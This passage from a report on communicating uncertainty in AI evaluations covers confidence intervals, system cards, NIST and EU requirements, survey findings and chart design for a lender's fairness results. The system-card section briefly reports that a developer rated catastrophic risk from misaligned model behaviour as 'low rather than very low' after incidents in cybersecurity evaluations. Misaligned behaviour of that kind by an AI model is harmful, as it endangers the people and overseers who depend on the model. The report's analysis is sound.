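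The pages with the test results give neither sample sizes nor intervals. This hardly matters for the 24-percentage-point drop in accuracy, which would be hard to attribute to chance even with 100 cases. It matters more for fairness measures such as the false discovery rate, the share of people the model puts in a class who do not belong there. For one class, the rates for the two genders differ by 4 percentage points. If the rates are about 25% and the model put 100 people of each gender in that class, the interval for the gap runs from −8 to 16 points. With 10,000 of each, it runs from 2.8 to 5.2 points. The company has to decide whether the gap is negligible, and its decision could differ between these two cases.

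### System cards

AI laboratories publish long reports, called system cards, on the testing of their new models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's card for its November 2026 models. The card covers biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads, and includes a report by METR, an outside evaluator.

The system under test includes the safeguards around the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A cybersecurity score for Mythos therefore does not show what a member of the public could do with Fable, and a record that named only the underlying model would not show which of the two was tested.

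The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, expresses uncertainty in words. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A judgement in words is reasonable because nobody has a sample of catastrophes from which to compute an interval, but readers would learn more if the company gave the range of probabilities it means by "low".

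The same summary also uses words instead of numbers for results that the company did measure. It states that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card. The company could report an interval for each gap, because the gaps come from scores on a known set of tasks. Readers cannot tell from the summary's wording alone how large the gaps are or whether chance could explain the smaller ones.

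NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes error bars in a chart comparing how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and other models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The caption labels the bars as 95% confidence intervals, which prevents the common mistake of reading them as one standard error long. It does not specify whether they reflect variation from the choice of tasks or variation between repeated runs. On the ExpertCrowd-SWE programming benchmark, intervals reflecting the choice of tasks were several times wider than those reflecting repeated runs.

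System cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company added a dated list of corrections. Some figures had the wrong model name. The card had also listed the setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark as "max effort" instead of "high effort", so someone who tried to reproduce that result from the first version would have used the wrong setting. A validator who cites a system card should record the version's date as well as the title.

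### What guidelines and laws require

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guideline on testing language models with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with scores, and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure. The public could comment until 31 March.

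The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of government bodies that test AI, and its ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. Its *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, builds on NIST's draft with advice for outside evaluators. It advises them to define what they are measuring before the test and to state what the definition leaves out. If they revise their prompts or marking schemes, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

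With this record, readers can tell whether the evaluator tried several prompts and reported only the best score, which would tend to be too high. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

NIST is extending its guidance to tests that involve people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than with ordinary tools such as an internet search. Documentation may also get its own standard, since in 2025 NIST named the documentation of AI models and datasets as one of the first two topics in a pilot project on drafting AI standards.

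The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used.

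Neither text mentions confidence intervals. A lender could apparently declare an overall accuracy of 85%, and a figure for group B based on 100 people, without giving the margin of error for either. Requiring accuracy to be reported by group makes this problem worse because it produces figures from small samples.

The Act originally applied these duties to credit models from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Lenders should check the current text for the date that applies to their models. The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both inside and outside the test conditions.

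### What evaluators report

Published work often falls short of these recommendations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure that Arawjo cites comes from this survey.

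The 16.0% is an estimate. If we treat the 445 papers as a random sample of such work, the interval runs from about 13% to 20%. The figure also depends on the judgement of the 29 reviewers. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with a generous allowance for disagreement, most papers would still lack any statistics. Practice may have improved since 2024.

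The review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, while 39.3% relied at least partly on convenient data. For most benchmarks, readers therefore have to judge how well the questions represent the wider population, even if the paper reports an interval for generalized accuracy.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results that developers and evaluators had published in leaderboards, model cards and other sources, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and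 the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may appear in documents that the collection missed, so developers and evaluators may have reported more settings than these figures show.

Records can also be ambiguous about which test produced a score. For example, Reuel and colleagues found that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" came from one part of MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark. Their cards therefore list the benchmark family, the specific benchmark, the part used and the scoring rule for each score.

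Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one source, so readers can rarely check one evaluator's score against another's. Reuel and colleagues looked separately at 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold above which their software displays a warning.

The fixed limit ignores sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. On a benchmark of 100 questions, with a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across them, two runs by different evaluators with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points about one time in three. On a benchmark of 10,000 such questions, a gap of 2 points would almost certainly reflect a real difference in how the evaluators ran the test, but the software would not flag it. A limit based on the standard error of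 the difference would work better in both cases.

### How people read uncertainty

People often leave out intervals because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about topics such as migration and global warming, presented as a number alone, a number with a range, or a number with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

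The lender can therefore expect to lose little trust by giving a range. These experiments used official statistics rather than AI test results, though, and readers can trust a result without understanding it. A range of 38% to 58% is more useful than a warning that the approval rate "may be higher or lower", because it shows how far off the reported rate might be.

Readers also give probability words different meanings. Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which assigns a probability range to each such phrase. Readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. A company that rates a risk as "low" should expect readers to disagree about what that means unless it gives a number in the same sentence.

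Numerical intervals can also mislead readers, even scientists. Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six statements about a confidence interval. All six were false, but on average both groups accepted more than three. A typical mistake is believing that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. This does little harm for the lender's accuracy, because a Bayesian interval, which does have that meaning, is almost identical. It is more dangerous to think that the 95% allows for errors such as wrong repayment records or missing applicants.

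People also misjudge differences when they compare error bars by eye. Belia and colleagues (2005) asked 473 published researchers to adjust a chart until two averages were just significantly different. Many were far off, and many did not consider whether both averages came from the same people. The lender's two rival models show how this could happen. Their accuracy intervals, 83.4% to 86.6% and 84.5% to 87.5%, overlap heavily. But both models were tested on the same borrowers, and the paired interval for the difference, 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, excludes zero. A validator who wants readers to compare two models should plot the difference and its interval.

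Error bars on averages can also make an effect look more important than it is. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed people how far ordinary and better equipment travelled in an imaginary sliding contest, then asked how much they would pay for the better equipment. Some saw confidence intervals around the average distances, and others saw prediction intervals, which show the range of individual results. People who saw confidence intervals offered more money and overestimated how much the equipment would help.

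The same thing could happen with a chart of the lender's results. Suppose the model's scores average 62 for employees and 60 for self-employed people, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group and 1,000 people in each. The 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.6 points either side of the averages, so the groups look far apart on the chart. But a randomly chosen employee would outscore a randomly chosen self-employed person only about 56% of the time. The validator could add this percentage to the chart, or show the spread of individual scores next to the averages.

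The wrong kind of interval can make people distrust a useful model. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* gives the example of a tool that predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer. If the tool shows 95% intervals, the intervals for many healthy patients may include early-stage cancer, and doctors may start to ignore its predictions altogether. A narrower interval, covering the middle half of the likely outcomes, might be more useful for this task.

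There is less evidence on how people read documents about AI models. Rao and colleagues designed a report that lists a model's risks for each use, with ways to reduce them. In one study, 50 developers compared it with an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred it (interval 60% to 84%). In another, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for a task. With the new report, they gave better arguments for their choices and were more cautious, but more careful reasoning does not guarantee a better choice. The new report differed from the model card in several ways, so the studies do not show which change helped.

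Reuel and colleagues found in interviews that different readers need different amounts of detail. Their cards have a research view, which lists each missing setting by name, and a summary view for policymakers, which describes the same omission as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both views use the same underlying record, so the summary cannot become inconsistent with the research view.

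### Tables, plots, radar charts and frequencies

A regulator needs a table with the counts because they may want to check the calculations or compare several lenders. In New York City's published hiring audits, missing counts and unclear comparison groups often made such checks and comparisons impossible. A table is a poor way to show uncertainty to a busy manager because they have to compare the limits of each interval with the threshold in their head.

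An interval plot shows that comparison directly. For the lender's ratio, it would have a dot at 0.80, a horizontal line from 0.65 to 0.98, and vertical lines at the threshold of 0.80 and at 1, where the groups have equal approval rates. The manager can see at once that the interval lies entirely below 1 and extends to both sides of the threshold. A dot is better than a solid bar because, when the top of a bar marks an average, people think values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above it (Newman and Scholl, 2012).

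Radar charts are a popular way to show several dimensions of trust together. Each dimension has its own axis from a common centre, and a line joins the scores to form a polygon. Readers notice the polygon's area, but it is a poor summary of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the area. The area also depends on the order of the axes. If a model scores 100 on two of five dimensions and 40 on the other three, the area is about 20% larger when the two high scores are next to each other than when they are apart.

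Intervals are hard to read on a radar chart because they turn the outline into a band of varying width. For a single model, an interval plot with one row per dimension shows the same information and avoids this problem. Like an overall score, a radar chart is at most a quick way to choose which models to examine first.

Loan applicants will usually find frequencies easier to understand than percentages of percentages. Suppose an applicant from group B wants to know how often people in the group whom the model approves repay their loans. In percentages, 60% of group B repaid, and the model would approve 75% of those who repaid and 7.5% of those who did not. Few people could work out the answer from these figures. In frequencies, 60 of 100 people repaid, and the model would approve 45 of them and 3 of the 40 who did not repay. So 45 of the 48 people the model would approve repaid, or about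 94%.

McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 20 years of experiments on problems of this kind. On average, about 4% of people solved them when the numbers were given as percentages, and 24% when they were given as frequencies. Most people failed even with frequencies, so the lender should state the answers that matter to applicants instead of leaving them to do the arithmetic. It should also use the same total for both groups, because "48 out of 100" is easier to compare with "60 out of 100" than with "1,140 out of 1,900".

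The lender can test its wording before using it, as Richards and colleagues recommend for FactSheets. It could show a draft to 20 people who resemble the intended readers and ask whether the model has met the 0.80 threshold. The correct answer is that the test was inconclusive. If 17 people answer correctly, the interval for the share of readers who would understand is 64% to 95%. This is too wide to prove that the draft is clear, but the lender may learn from the three wrong answers which sentence to rewrite.

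### One result for three readers

The regulator's version contains the counts, the intervals and the errors left out, so that a specialist can check the conclusion.

> The model would approve 48 of 100 borrowers in group B (48%) and 1,140 of 1,900 in group A (60%). The selection-rate ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.98. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower rate in group B. It includes our threshold of 0.80, so the test does not establish whether the model meets it. Among borrowers who repaid, the model would approve 45 of 60 in group B (75%) and 1,094 of 1,330 in group A (82%), a gap of 7 percentage points with an interval from −4 to 18. These intervals cover only sampling error, not similarities between borrowers who applied through the same agent or changes in applicants since 2023. The results apply to people who pass our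 current screening. We fixed the main measure and the threshold before the test, and the attached record lists every comparison we made.

This version leads to the decision the manager has to make. The interval plot would go beside it.

> The model approves people in group B less often than people in group A, and this is probably not due to chance. We cannot yet tell whether the gap is within our limit. Group B's approval rate is 80% of group A's, which is exactly the limit, but the true figure could plausibly be between 65% and 98%. If we tested 400 people from group B instead of 100 and got the same result, the range would narrow to between 72% and 89%, and we still could not tell whether the gap is within the limit. You need to decide whether to use the model while we collect more data. If you do, we recommend that loan officers review every refusal close to the cut-off.

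For the loan applicant, the lender would replace "group A" and "group B" with the groups' real names. This version uses frequencies and keeps the range, but leaves out the ratio and the threshold.

> We use a computer model to help us decide who gets a loan. When we tested it on past borrowers, it would have approved 48 out of every 100 people in group B and 60 out of every 100 in group A. We had records for only 100 people in group B, so the true figure for that group could be from about 38 to 58 out of every 100. We are collecting more records to narrow that range. These figures are about groups of people, so they cannot show whether our decision about you was right. If we refused your application, our letter gives the reasons, and you can ask a loan officer to review the decision.
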